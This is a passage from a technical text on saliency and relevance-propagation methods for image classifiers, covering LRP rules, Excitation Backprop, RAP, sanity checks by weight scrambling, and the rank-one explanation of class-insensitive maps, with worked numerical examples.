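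After purging, RSP scales the values so that the positive relevance is twice the negative relevance. It passes the two kinds down separately, and then doubles all the scores and subtracts the original total in equal parts from the active neurons. For example, suppose that three active neurons, on the target, the background and a rival, have relevances of 6, 0 and −3. The total is 3, so each neuron loses 1 after the doubling:

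(2·6 − 1, 2·0 − 1, 2·(−3) − 1) = (11, −1, −7)

The total is still 3. A negative score in RSP can therefore mean that a region supports a rival or that it has little influence, and only the size of the score helps distinguish the two. RSP repeats the process from the purging step in each layer and uses the zᴮ rule for the pixels.

Nam and colleagues tested how often the highest score fell on the target object in the difficult VOC07 photographs. The table shows the results for classes the network predicted.

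| Method | VGG-16 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 92.4% | 93.2% |
| RSP | 90.3% | 83.6% |
| RSP, contrastive version | 79.1% | 89.3% |
| Contrastive Excitation Backprop | 78.4% | 88.7% |

RSP clearly beat contrastive Excitation Backprop on VGG-16 but lost to it on ResNet-50. The contrastive version of RSP, which takes its starting values from contrastive Excitation Backprop, did slightly better than that method on both networks. The comparison probably understates how well Excitation Backprop can perform, because every method except Grad-CAM had to propagate its scores down to the first convolutional layer, and Excitation Backprop normally stops earlier.

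Grad-CAM had the best results on both networks, and standard RSP gets its class information from the same gradients. RSP's advantage over Grad-CAM is finer detail, but it can't separate classes that the gradients don't separate. Nam and colleagues show a case where a ResNet classified a single object as two different things and the starting maps for the two classes overlapped.

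## Where the rules coincide and where they part

The gradient, LRP, Excitation Backprop and RAP all compute their scores in the same form. They start with a number at the output and multiply it by one matrix per layer:

map = start · B₁ · B₂ · … · Bₙ

B₁ belongs to the top layer and Bₙ to the layer next to the inputs. In each matrix, the entry in row k and column j sets how much of upper neuron k's score goes to lower neuron j. Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2020) use this form in *When Explanations Lie* to study why some maps barely depend on the class. As more non-negative matrices are multiplied together, the result depends less and less on the starting scores. This form also makes it easy to see which rules are the same.

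| Rule | Entry for upper neuron k and lower neuron j | Start | Top row in the small network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | wⱼₖ if k is on, otherwise 0 | 1 | (1, −1) |
| LRP-0 | zⱼₖ / zₖ | 7 | (13/7, −6/7) |
| LRP-αβ, α = 2, β = 1 | 2 · positive share − 1 · negative share | 7 | (2, −1) |
| z⁺ rule | positive share | 7 | (1, 0) |
| RAP, top layer only | absolute share | 7 | (13/19, 6/19) |

None of the lower-layer weights in this network is negative, so the four relevance rules have the same lower matrix, with rows (4/13, 3/13, 6/13) for h₁ and (0, 0, 1) for h₂. Their maps therefore differ only because of two numbers in the top row.

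Each row of a relevance rule adds up to 1, which guarantees conservation, whereas the gradient's rows can have any sum. RAP's lower layers also fit this pattern, including the equal subtraction, but their rows contain small negative entries for active neurons that have no connection to neuron k.

Guided Backprop doesn't fit, because it blocks signals according to their sign. Starting with 1 at the output of the small network gives (1, 3, 2). Starting with −1 should give the same map with the signs reversed, but it gives (0, 0, 2), because the signal now passes through h₂ instead of h₁.

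### Why LRP-0 equals gradient × input

LRP-0 divides by every neuron's weighted sum, and the gradient involves no division. The two still lead to the same map in a ReLU network because the divisions cancel from layer to layer. The proof shows that the relevance of every neuron k is its activation times its gradient:

Rₖ = aₖ · ∂y/∂aₖ

This holds at the output, where the relevance is y and the gradient of y with respect to itself is 1. Now suppose that it holds for every neuron in some layer. For neuron j in the layer below, LRP-0 gives

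Rⱼ = Σₖ (aⱼ·wⱼₖ / zₖ) · aₖ · ∂y/∂aₖ = aⱼ · Σₖ wⱼₖ · (aₖ / zₖ) · ∂y/∂aₖ

The ratio aₖ/zₖ is 1 when a ReLU neuron is on, because its activation equals its weighted sum, and 0 when it is off. ReLU's derivative has the same values, so the sum is the chain rule's formula for ∂y/∂aⱼ. The statement therefore holds for the lower layer too, and repeating the step down to the inputs gives xᵢ · ∂y/∂xᵢ.

*Not Just a Black Box* made a version of this argument in 2016. Later that year Kindermans, Müller and colleagues (2016), in *Investigating the influence of noise and distractors*, gave an induction proof for networks with ReLU and max pooling. Ancona and colleagues then generalised it to other activation functions. The equivalence depends on several conditions:

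- The ratio of activation to weighted sum must equal the derivative. *Not Just a Black Box* asks only for piecewise linear activation functions, which is slightly too broad. A ReLU capped at 6 is piecewise linear, but at a weighted sum of 8 the ratio is 0.75 and the derivative is 0.
- The weighted sum must include the bias. Without it in the denominator, LRP-0 would give x a score of 1 instead of 11 in the earlier example of ReLU(x − 10).
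- The stabilising term ε must be negligible.
- Relevance must start from the logit. A probability has passed through softmax, which breaks the first condition.
- Every layer must use LRP-0. Composite LRP, which most practitioners use, is therefore not gradient × input.

For other activation functions, Ancona and colleagues proved that LRP-ε with a negligible ε is still gradient × input, except that aₖ/zₖ replaces the derivative. If the function is zero at zero, this ratio is its average slope between 0 and zₖ. For tanh at a weighted sum of 2, the ratio is 0.48 and the derivative is only 0.07, so saturation affects LRP less. The sigmoid is a problem because it outputs 0.5 at zero, which makes the ratio about 50 at a weighted sum of 0.01 and about −50 at −0.01. In their tests on handwritten digits, LRP-ε with sigmoid neurons concentrated the scores on a few pixels and failed to give meaningful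 maps.

Multiplying by the input makes LRP-0 sensitive to noise in the image. Kindermans and colleagues trained a network with 200 hidden neurons on handwritten digits and added increasing amounts of noise. The gradient map stayed fairly stable, but the LRP-0 map got worse as the noise increased. Without noise, the LRP-0 map was crisp, partly because the background pixels were zero.

Because of the equivalence, a comparison on a ReLU network should count LRP-ε and gradient × input as one method. Nam and colleagues used one result for both when they tested RAP. They also used it for DeepLIFT, but Ancona and colleagues had proved DeepLIFT equivalent only for networks without biases, and VGG-16, one of the networks in the test, has biases.

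### Excitation Backprop and the z⁺ rule

Excitation Backprop keeps the connections with positive weights, and the z⁺ rule keeps the positive contributions. If no activation is negative, these are the same terms, and both rules divide them by the same total, so their matrices are identical.

The z⁺ rule and Excitation Backprop differ if activations can be negative. Suppose a neuron has inputs 3 and −2 with weights 1 and −1, which contribute 3 and 2. The z⁺ rule gives 60% of the relevance to the first input and 40% to the second. Excitation Backprop drops the second input because its weight is negative and gives all the relevance to the first.

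In a ReLU network, Excitation Backprop and LRP's z⁺ rule differ only at the start and end of the calculation. Excitation Backprop starts from 1, or from probabilities spread over several outputs, and the z⁺ rule starts from the logit. The different starting values usually change only the scale of the map, but if the logit is negative, every z⁺ score is negative while the Excitation Backprop map stays positive. Zhang and colleagues stop at an intermediate layer, leaving off the last few matrices, while LRP usually continues to the pixels with the zᴮ rule. Two published maps can therefore look quite different even though both methods use the same matrices for the layers they both cover.

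The induction above also shows that the z⁺ rule equals gradient × input with two changes to the gradient: only positive weights count, and the ReLU derivative becomes aₖ/zₖ⁺, where zₖ⁺ is the sum of the neuron's positive contributions. In the small network, the positive weights give a modified gradient of (1, 3, 2), and the factor at the output is 7/13. Multiplying the modified gradient by this factor and by the inputs gives (2.15, 1.62, 3.23), as before.

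Zheng, Sang and Xu (2025), in *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective*, similarly describe the z⁺ rule as a gradient that filters out negative weights. They ignore the rescaling, arguing that software normalises the map for display anyway. But the factor aₖ/zₖ⁺ varies from neuron to neuron, so a single normalisation at the end can't replace the rescaling. In network B, the example that Vukadin and colleagues used against the z⁺ rule, the factors are 1/2 and 1/6. The map is (1, 1) with them and (2, 6) without them.

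### Replacing the derivative

These propagation methods replace the derivative with another rule in the backward pass. The network is still the same differentiable function, so it would be a mistake to call the methods "non-differentiable".

Ordinary gradient software can compute LRP-ε. Ancona and colleagues implemented it in a few lines of code by replacing the derivative at each neuron with the neuron's output divided by its input. The software then calculates a "gradient" as usual and multiplies it by the network's input. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* (2020) uses a similar "modified gradient view" to apply LRP to VGG-16 and ResNet-50.

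The maps can also be differentiable. *Training with Explanations Alone* (2024) classifies LRP as a differentiable explanation and uses LRP-ε maps as a training target, which requires calculating how a map changes with the network's weights.

The scores differ in meaning. A gradient predicts how a small change in the input affects y, whereas the z⁺ score of 3.23 for x₃ doesn't correspond to any change in y. Ancona and colleagues note that the results of such backward passes are hard to relate directly to a change in the output.

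### The maps side by side

The table gives the small network's results. The Excitation Backprop values are multiplied by 7 so that their total matches the z⁺ rule's. The last row comes from setting each of the network's inputs to zero in turn.

| Method | Scores for x₁, x₂, x₃ | Question that the ranking answers |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | (1, 3, 0) | Which input changes y fastest? |
| Gradient × input, LRP-0 | (4, 3, 0) | What is each input's net contribution to y? |
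| z⁺ rule, Excitation Backprop × 7 | (2.15, 1.62, 3.23) | Which inputs activated the neurons that support y? |
| Contrastive Excitation Backprop | (0.31, 0.23, 0) | Which inputs favour the class over its opposite? |
| RAP | (1.47, 1.11, 4.42) | Which inputs does the network use most, for or against y? |
| Fall in y with the input at zero | (4, 3, 0) | How much of y depends on this input alone? |

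The gradient ranks x₂ first, the z⁺ rule and RAP rank x₃ first, and the other methods rank x₁ first. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) considers LRP better suited to checking which variables a network relies on than to finding out how unstable a physical system is, which is a matter of sensitivity.

LRP-0 predicts the effect of removing an input perfectly here because the small network is linear as long as no input is negative, computing y = x₁ + 3·x₂. Ancona and colleagues proved that gradient × input, LRP-ε, Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT and removing one input at a time all agree when a network behaves linearly. When it doesn't, none of these methods can correctly predict the effect of removing every possible group of inputs, because one number per input can't describe how the inputs interact. They also found that all the methods gave equivalent results on a very shallow,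 nearly linear network that judged the sentiment of film reviews.

The argument Nam and colleagues made for RAP supports ranking x₃ first, because the network uses x₃ heavily even though its effects cancel. It supplies 6 of the 13 units in h₁ and all 6 in h₂, in total more than the other two inputs combined. *Hidden Conflicts in Neural Networks and Their Implications for Explainability* (2023) makes the related argument that gradient-based methods generally fail to capture conflicts between features. The zero for x₃ also doesn't show that its effects stop cancelling once h₂ switches off. If x₃ could fall to −1, h₂ would be off, h₁ would drop to 5, and y would fall from 7 to 5.

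But if the inputs are pixel values that can't be negative, x₃ never affects y. A network with no connection to x₃ could produce the same outputs, and the z⁺ rule would then give (4, 3, 0). The rule's result therefore depends on how the function is written. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (2025) proves the same kind of dependence for a transformer rule. Ranking x₃ first is a reasonable description of the activity inside this particular network, but it is wrong as an explanation of why y is 7.

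### Moving from one rule to the other

LRP-γ moves from the LRP-0 map to the z⁺ map as γ grows. For the small network, the scores are

R(x₁) = 28·(1 + γ) / (7 + 13γ)

R(x₂) = 21·(1 + γ) / (7 + 13γ)

R(x₃) = 42·γ / (7 + 13γ)

| γ | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (LRP-0) | 4 | 3 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 3.41 | 2.56 | 1.02 |
| 1 | 2.8 | 2.1 | 2.1 |
| 2 | 2.55 | 1.91 | 2.55 |
| 10 | 2.25 | 1.69 | 3.07 |
| very large (z⁺ rule) | 2.15 | 1.62 | 3.23 |

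Input x₃ receives more relevance than x₂ when γ > 1 and more than x₁ when γ > 2. The total relevance stays at 7 throughout, so checking conservation would not reveal the change in ranking.

All the change comes from the output layer, where γ gives extra influence to h₁ but not to h₂. In the lower layer, γ multiplies every weight by the same factor and has no effect.

### Bounds on the scores, and what extreme settings do

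Binder and colleagues, whose paper appeared in the Findings track of the CVPR 2026 computer vision conference, used the matrix form to work out how large LRP scores can get. Suppose relevance starts with a total of 1 and LRP-αβ passes it down t layers, with α = 1 + β. The positive scores then add up to at most

2ᵗ⁻¹ · (1 + β)ᵗ

and the negative scores to no less than −2ᵗ⁻¹ · β · (1 + β)ᵗ⁻¹ when β is above zero. With β = 0, which is the z⁺ rule, no score is negative and the total never exceeds 1. With β = 1, the limits are 8 and −4 after two layers, and the upper one is above 500,000 after ten.

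These are worst cases. In the small network, scaling the β = 1 map to a total of 1 gives positive scores that sum to 1.08 and negative scores that sum to −0.08.

LRP-γ needs an extra condition because its denominator can come close to zero. The total magnitude of the negative contributions, divided by the square root of γ, must be smaller than the total of the positive ones. Suppose a neuron receives contributions of 10 and −21 and is active only because of a bias of 12. The backward pass leaves out the bias, so with γ = 1 the denominator is 20 − 21 = −1. The supporting input then gets −20 times the neuron's relevance and the opposing input gets 21 times. With γ = 10, the denominator is 89 and the shares are a sensible 1.24 and −0.24. The condition requires γ to be above 4.41 for this neuron.

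Binder and colleagues tested how quickly averages of maps stabilize, using 1,000 ImageNet images and three classifiers. For each image, they computed two independent averages over altered copies and measured the distance between them. On ResNet-50 with 25 noisy copies, the distance was 447 times as large for gradients as for LRP with β = 0. Most of that gap reflects the scale of the scores. After they scaled the averages to the same overall size, the ratio was 2.2, and LRP with β = 1 had no advantage. They did not check whether the networks met the condition for LRP-γ.

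Binder and colleagues show in their supplementary material that extreme settings also harm faithfulness. In a test that altered the highest-ranked pixels first, the maps performed worse on all three classifiers when β was too high or γ too low. For Swin-V2-Tiny, a transformer, they give γ = 10 as an example of too low a value and γ = 1,000 as a suitable one.

In the small network, by contrast, the lowest γ best predicts the effect of removing inputs, and γ = 10 is already close to the z⁺ rule. The difference probably arises because large networks contain many neurons whose positive and negative contributions almost cancel. A low γ turns these contributions into huge scores of opposite sign, as in the example with 10 and −21, and the errors multiply from layer to layer. A γ that works for one network may therefore be far too low for another.

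## Why some rules give nearly the same map for every class

The z⁺ rule may give nearly the same map for "cat" and "dog" in the same photograph, although the two maps should differ. Sixt and colleagues used this rule on VGG-16 to explain "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" for one photograph, and scaled each map to run from 0 to 1. The absolute difference between the maps (their L1 distance) was 0.000371. Methods whose maps barely change with the class are called class-insensitive.

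A related test keeps the class and changes the network.

### Scrambling the weights

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, proposed replacing a network's trained weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the top down, and recomputing the map after each step. Randomizing the weights ruins the classifier, so a map that depends on what the classifier learned should change. If the map stays the same, it can't help anyone find a fault in the randomized layers.

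Suppose that scrambling changes the small network's output weights from 1 and −1 to 0.5 and −2, so that y falls from 7 to −5.5.

| Method | Original map | Map after scrambling |
|---|---|---|
| LRP-0 | (4, 3, 0) | (2, 1.5, −9) |
| z⁺ rule | (2.15, 1.62, 3.23) | (−1.69, −1.27, −2.54) |
| Excitation Backprop | (0.31, 0.23, 0.46) | (0.31, 0.23, 0.46) |

Excitation Backprop gives exactly the same map, and the z⁺ rule gives the same pattern with the signs reversed, because h₁ is still the only hidden neuron with a positive output weight. If the random draw had made h₂'s output weight positive, both maps would have changed.

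Adebayo and colleagues ran the test on an ImageNet classifier and on smaller networks for digits and clothing. The gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed, but the Guided Backprop and Guided Grad-CAM maps did not, no matter how many layers were randomized. Sixt and colleagues later found that a bug in the code had kept these two methods' maps identical when early layers were randomized. The Guided Backprop maps that Sixt and colleagues computed still did not depend on the later layers.

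Gradient × input and Integrated Gradients had mixed results. Both methods multiply by the image, so the outline of a bird stayed visible after several blocks of layers had become random. The rank correlation between the old and new signed scores dropped to about zero almost as soon as the top layers were random, but it stayed high for absolute values. The signs of the scores had changed, which someone who looked only at the pictures would have missed. Adebayo and colleagues also showed that an edge detector, which uses no network, produces pictures much like some attribution maps.

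In a second test, the same researchers trained networks on shuffled labels. The networks memorised more than 95% of their training labels but did no better than chance on new images. Guided Backprop still gave positive scores to most of a handwritten digit.

LRP has the same weakness. In *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019), LRP maps for VGG-16 still showed the structure of a bird after several of the network's blocks were randomized.

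### Long products of non-negative matrices

Sixt and colleagues traced the nearly identical maps to the z⁺ rule's matrices, which have no negative entries. Each multiplication by one of these matrices mixes the relevance a little more.

Two neurons per layer are enough to show this. Suppose that every layer uses the matrix

[[0.7, 0.4], [0.3, 0.6]]

Each column lists the shares of relevance that one upper neuron passes down, so this is the transpose of the layout in the previous section. The first upper neuron passes 0.7 of its relevance to the first lower neuron and 0.3 to the second. Class A starts with all its relevance on the first upper neuron, and class B starts with all of it on the second.

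| Layers passed | Map for class A | Map for class B | Gap | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.700, 0.300) | (0.400, 0.600) | 0.3 | 0.84 |
| 2 | (0.610, 0.390) | (0.520, 0.480) | 0.09 | 0.98 |
| 3 | (0.583, 0.417) | (0.556, 0.444) | 0.027 | 0.999 |
| 5 | (0.572, 0.428) | (0.570, 0.430) | 0.002 | 0.99999 |

Each layer multiplies the gap by 0.3, so after five layers it is 0.3⁵ ≈ 0.002. Both maps approach (4/7, 3/7), which depends on the layers below the classes and not on the classes. Cosine similarity measures how closely two maps point in the same direction, and a value of 1 means they differ only in scale.

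The theorem generalises this example. Let A₁, A₂, A₃ and so on be non-negative matrices of limited size that approach a limit. The limit must not contain a column of zeros or two columns at right angles to each other. Then

A₁ · A₂ · A₃ · … = c · γᵀ

where c and γ are vectors. A matrix of this form has rank one, which means that all its columns are multiples of c. Multiplying it by any starting relevance gives c times a number. The top layer, which decides the class, can then change only the strength and sign of the map.

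The proof treats the columns of the first matrix as arrows with no negative coordinates, which together span a cone. Multiplying by another non-negative matrix produces new columns that are sums of the old ones with non-negative weights, so the new arrows lie inside the old cone. The cosine of the widest angle between arrows therefore never falls, and it can't exceed 1. Sixt and colleagues show that if its limit were below 1, later steps would keep raising it by at least a fixed factor, which is impossible. The limit must be 1, so the cone shrinks to a single line.

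The exclusions matter in practice. Two non-negative columns are at right angles only if the upper neurons pass relevance to entirely different lower neurons, so their relevance never mixes. This happens in a convolutional layer with 1 by 1 filters, where each position passes relevance only to itself. The pattern across channels then converges separately at each position, but one position can still be brighter than another. Larger filters overlap and mix positions gradually, while fully connected layers mix all positions at once.

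The theorem covers only the limit of infinitely many layers and gives no rate of convergence, so it doesn't show that 16 layers are enough. Sixt and colleagues therefore simulated random matrices with the same numbers of channels as VGG-16. The columns of non-negative matrices became identical, to within rounding error, after seven multiplications. Setting half the entries to zero slowed this only a little.

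### Tests on three networks

Sixt and colleagues then tested three real networks. VGG-16 and ResNet-50 were trained on ImageNet. The third network, with four convolutional and two fully connected layers, was trained on the small photographs of CIFAR-10. They ran three tests, using 200 validation images.

The first test compared the map for the correct class with the map for a randomly chosen class. It measured their similarity with SSIM (structural similarity), which compares the brightness, contrast and pattern of two images patch by patch and equals 1 if they are identical. One group of methods had scores very close to 1, and the other had scores between 0.4 and 0.8.

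The second test scrambled the weights from the last layer down. The same two groups appeared, and the first kept an SSIM close to 1 even when convolutional layers were random. Scrambling the last layer sometimes reversed the sign of a z⁺ map, as in the small network, so the researchers also compared the original with the reversed map and kept the higher score.

In the third test, the researchers left the network unchanged but replaced the relevance at a late layer with random numbers and passed these down. They did this with five different random starts per image and measured the cosine similarity of the results at each layer. In convolutional layers they calculated the similarity separately for each position, so there it measures local convergence.

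All the propagation methods except LRP-0 and DeepLIFT reached a similarity of at least 0.99. The z⁺ rule was among the fastest to converge, with a median similarity above 0.999999 even on the six-layer network. LRP-αβ with α = 2 and β = 1 also converged, although its matrices contain negative entries. With α = 5 and β = 4 it converged less on VGG-16, but the maps were noisier.

Guided Backprop failed these tests for a different reason. It isn't a fixed product of matrices, so the theorem doesn't cover it.

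Sixt and colleagues did not test RAP, which they list as an omission. Their theorem doesn't establish whether RAP converges either, because RAP's equal subtraction puts negative entries into its matrices. The similar RAP maps that Gur and colleagues found for two objects could come from convergence, from dropping the signs at the top, or from both.

### Why LRP-0 and DeepLIFT escape

Negative entries can keep two maps apart. Suppose that one upper neuron receives contributions of 7 and −2, and another receives −1 and 6. LRP-0 divides by the totals, 5 in both cases, which gives the matrix

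[[1.4, −0.2], [−0.4, 1.2]]

The columns still add up to 1, but the gap is now 1.6. Five such layers increase it to 1.6⁵ ≈ 10.5. The class still affects the map, but the scores grow far larger than the relevance that entered, which is the noise that the z⁺ rule was meant to avoid.

DeepLIFT compares the input with a reference, such as a black or blurred image. Its simpler version replaces each ReLU's derivative with the change in the neuron's output divided by the change in its weighted sum. In the earlier saturation example, f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x) and x = 2. With a reference of 0, the weighted sum goes from 1 to −1 and the ReLU's output from 1 to 0, so the ratio is 0.5. DeepLIFT gives x a score of 2 · 0.5 = 1, the same as Integrated Gradients.

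DeepLIFT also tracks positive and negative relevance separately, but lets them mix. For a neuron whose activation is above its reference value, positive weights add positive relevance to the positive total, and negative weights add relevance from the negative total. When Sixt and colleagues removed this mixing to test whether it mattered, the method converged about as fast as the z⁺ rule, as their theory predicted.

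### Partial remedies

Composite LRP keeps negative contributions in the fully connected layers, so its maps for VGG-16, which has three such layers, do respond to scrambling. Sixt and colleagues found that scrambling mostly changed how bright each region was. Convergence began as soon as the relevance reached the convolutional layers, so the upper layers could no longer affect which details were highlighted.

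Composite LRP helps less in ResNet-50, which has only one fully connected layer. Average pooling sends the same signal to every position below it. The last convolutional grid has 7 by 7 positions, so a few 3 by 3 filters can mix relevance across most of it.

Contrastive maps remove what the maps for two classes share, but they can't restore information that mixing across layers has already removed. In the example with two neurons, subtracting class B's map from class A's leaves (0.3, −0.3) after one layer and (0.002, −0.002) after five. Scaling the result for display enlarges the remaining difference, so the second map looks as strong as the first.

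The remaining difference can still be useful. It made contrastive Excitation Backprop clearly more accurate than the plain version on GoogleNet. That network has only one fully connected layer, and the method stopped at an intermediate layer, so the relevance passed through fewer matrices than in a full backward pass. Sixt and colleagues expect that with more fully connected layers, contrastive maps would again become insensitive to the class.

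### The case against the scrambling test

Several of LRP's inventors defended the method in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022). The paper starts from conflicting test results. Guided Backprop and LRP do poorly in tests that scramble the network, but do better than gradients in tests that blur the highest-ranked parts of the image.

Their first objection is that noise gets the best possible score. For two patches with the same average, SSIM is approximately

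2 · covariance / (variance of patch 1 + variance of patch 2)

Two identical patches have an SSIM score of 1. A method that produced new random numbers each time would have a covariance near 0 and therefore a score near 0, so it would pass easily while explaining nothing. Binder and colleagues proved that zero covariance minimises SSIM unless the two maps are negatively related, and that the same holds for rank correlation. Gradients in deep networks resemble noise, so a gradient map may change a lot partly because it is noisy.

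The second objection is that a scrambled network still has much in common with the original, so a good map should not change completely. The paper gives three reasons.

- The lower layers are still intact. If they don't respond to the surface of a lake, nothing above them can, and the lake should get a low score before and after scrambling. The researchers saw this in VGG-16 with everything above layer 12 scrambled.
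- Skip connections carry activations around the scrambled layer. In a ResNet-34 with one random convolutional layer, the logits still correlated with the original ones. The part of the LRP map that came through the skip connection was practically unchanged.
- Large activations tend to keep their influence even when the weights above them are random.

The third reason comes with a formula. Take a group of large activations and a group of small ones, with every large activation at least K times as big as every small one, and draw random weights centred on zero. If the large group's total contribution is positive, the chance that the small group's total exceeds it is at most

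1/2 − (1/π) · arctan( K / √(n_small / n_large) )

For groups of equal size and K = 10, this is about 3%. If there are 100 small activations for every large one, it rises to 25%. The proof covers a single neuron, and the evidence for whole networks is experimental.

Binder and colleagues still accept that changing a network's parameters should change its explanation. But they want researchers to scramble parameters only to test whether the map changes at all, not to rank the methods that pass.

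The choice of images matters too. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used images of two objects, only one of which determined the label. Both the gradient and Guided Backprop highlighted the object that determined the label, and their maps differed clearly from those for a random network. Both therefore passed, which suggests that Guided Backprop's earlier failure depended partly on the task.

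### Maps that resemble the input

In one explanation, Zheng and colleagues argue that maps from Guided Backprop, the z⁺ rule and related methods show the input information the network uses, and that it is a mistake to read them as importance scores. Their central concept is input alignment, the cosine similarity between the map and the image.

Neurons that are on have weights that point roughly the same way as the input, so adding those weights without subtraction gives something like the input. For example, suppose the input is (1, 0) and four hidden neurons have the weights (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1). Only the first two switch on. If their output weights are 1 and −1, the gradient is (1, 1) − (1, −1) = (0, 2), which has an alignment of 0. Guided Backprop drops the negative signal and gives (1, 1), which has an alignment of 0.71.

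Zheng and colleagues proved that in a network with one hidden layer, the map approaches the input if the layer is large enough and its random weights favour no direction. A second theorem shows why this effect can build up over several layers. If the relevance arriving at a layer already resembles that layer's activations, the layer below gets a better-aligned map than it would from random relevance. The proof assumes that the weight vectors have equal length and are at right angles to one another. Large random layers nearly meet this condition, but the trained VGG-16 meets it less closely, and its maps were less aligned with the image.

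Scrambling replaces one set of random-looking directions with another, so on this account the maps should survive it, but deleting weights should do more damage. In one experiment on VGG-16, the researchers kept only 0.25% of the inputs to a fully connected layer and only the first row and column of each convolutional filter. This removed much of the maps' content, which scrambling had not done.

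Zheng and colleagues present this as evidence against the rank-one explanation, which they take to predict that no change to the top layers can matter. But the theorem does not cover columns at right angles, and deleting weights makes such columns more likely. Convolutional layers also converge mainly within each position, so relevance that enters at only a few positions may stay near them. The experiment shows that later layers can matter, but it does not contradict the theorem.

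They also tested whether large activations explain the unchanged maps. They passed relevance down from only the largest 10% of a layer's activations, and then from only the smallest 10% of its positive activations. From high layers, the two maps were practically the same, which counts against large activations as the main cause. The rank-one theorem also predicts this result for the z⁺ rule, since it implies that the starting point should hardly matter.

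The claim that the maps show information "used" in the decision is harder to support. A random network has learned nothing, yet its maps resemble the image most closely. The maps from the trained VGG-16 did lose leaves and branches while keeping the edges of a bird, so they reflect some of what the network filters out. We can infer from this what reaches the upper layers, but not which class it supports.

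### Which claims survive

The strongest claim left after these objections is that the z⁺ rule becomes class-insensitive when applied through many layers. The objections to scrambling weights don't apply, because the tests with random classes and random relevance don't change the network's weights. Noise can't explain the result either, since noise lowers SSIM and these maps scored close to 1. The maps for a cat and a spaniel should not be practically identical, though some similarity between classes is reasonable because an empty lake may be irrelevant to all of them.

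Excitation Backprop has the same problem because it uses the same matrices. How serious the problem is depends on how many layers the relevance passes through and how much those layers mix positions.

A greater change after scrambling doesn't make a method better, so the test can't rank the gradient above LRP. A map that fails the test may still be useful for some purposes. Sixt and colleagues give the example of brain scans in Alzheimer's disease, where local features may be enough and the image contains little conflicting evidence. Input alignment is a better explanation for Guided Backprop than the rank-one theorem, which doesn't apply to it.

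### Splitting a network into two monotone parts

If dropping negative evidence causes the problem, a method could keep that evidence in a separate calculation. *Hidden Monotonicity* (Zimmermann and Loho, CVPR 2026) splits a trained ReLU network into two networks whose weights are all non-negative. Both are monotone, meaning their outputs never fall when an input rises. The original network's output is the first network's output minus the second's.

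The split rests on the identity

ReLU(a − b) = max(a, b) − b

where a collects the positive contributions to a neuron and b the size of the negative ones. The first network passes on max(a, b) and the second passes on b. For a = 2 and b = 5, the neuron is off and outputs 0, but the two networks both carry 5. They therefore keep information about a neuron that an ordinary ReLU would have erased.

In the small network, the first part is x₁ + 3·x₂ + 2·x₃ = 13 and the second is 2·x₃ = 6. Gradient × input gives (4, 3, 6) for the first and (0, 0, 6) for the second. Subtracting the second map from the first gives the LRP-0 map, (4, 3, 0). The separate maps show that x₃ scores zero there because it contributes 6 to each part.

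This is difficult in deep networks because nothing cancels within either part, so values can grow very large. In late layers of VGG-16, activations reached about 10¹⁸. To fix this, the values in both parts are rescaled or shifted together, and an offset, controlled by a setting α, is subtracted during the backward pass. At α = 0.5 the result is a multiple of the original gradient, and at α = 0 it is the raw gradient of the split network.

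Zimmermann and Loho tested this on 566 ImageNet photographs with outlined objects. SplitGrad, which averages the adjusted gradients over channels, put its highest score on the object in 90% of the photographs at α = 0.5, 96% at α = 0.35 and 40% at α = 0, compared with 46% for random maps. The α = 0 version uses long products of non-negative matrices, so its poor result is consistent with the rank-one theorem.

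SplitCAM applies a formula like LayerCAM's to the split network. Its best version found the object in 94% of photographs on VGG-16, compared with 89% for Guided Backprop, the best of the older methods. On ResNet-18 it scored about the same as LayerCAM, 97.2% compared with 97.1%. On VGG-16, LayerCAM was slightly better at finding pixels whose removal lowers the logit.

A third method, SplitLRP, applies LRP-ε with a tiny ε to the split network. Zimmermann and Loho scrambled the last three layers of VGG-16 and compared the maps before and after.

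| Method | Rank correlation after scrambling |
|---|---|
| SplitLRP | 0.999–1.000 |
| SplitCAM | 0.10–0.73 |
| SplitGrad | 0.15–0.71 |
| LayerCAM | 0.11–0.12 |
| Gradient × input | 0.08 |

The SplitLRP paper attributes the method's result to exploding gradients. The rank-one theorem offers a simpler explanation. When all weights and activations are non-negative, LRP-0 is the same as the z⁺ rule, so SplitLRP multiplies non-negative matrices at every layer, even though the split network has kept the evidence against the class. SplitCAM and SplitGrad avoid this because the offset brings subtraction back into the backward pass.

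## How far the maps agree with one another

Two maps for the same output can rank the inputs in opposite orders. In the small network, the gradient ranks them x₂, x₁, x₃, while Excitation Backprop ranks them x₃, x₁, x₂. Whether maps of real classifiers differ this much depends partly on how one measures agreement.

### Measures of agreement

Top-k overlap is the share of the k highest-ranked inputs that two maps have in common. A stricter version counts an input only if it also has the same rank in both maps. Spearman's rank correlation compares the complete rankings:

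ρ = 1 − 6 · Σ d² / (n · (n² − 1))

where n is the number of inputs and d is the difference between an input's two ranks. It is 1 for identical orders, about 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for reversed ones. The maps of the small network show how these measures can conflict.

| Maps compared | Top-2 overlap | Same rank, top 2 | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient and LRP-0 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
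| Gradient and z⁺ rule | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1 |
| z⁺ rule and RAP | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The gradient and LRP-0 select the same two inputs but rank them in opposite order. The z⁺ rule's ranking is the reverse of the gradient's, with x₁ second in both.

Structural similarity (SSIM) compares the scores themselves, patch by patch, so it can conflict with rank correlation too. Suppose a patch of four pixels has scores (1, 2, 3, 20) in one map and (3, 2, 1, 20) in a second. The two look almost the same, and their SSIM is 0.98, leaving out the stabilising constants. Their rank correlation is only 0.2, because the three faint pixels have changed order. A third map with scores (17, 18, 19, 20) has a rank correlation of 1 with the first but an SSIM of 0.15. Most pixels in a photograph's map may be faint, and their order can then dominate the rank correlation even though nobody would notice a change in that order.

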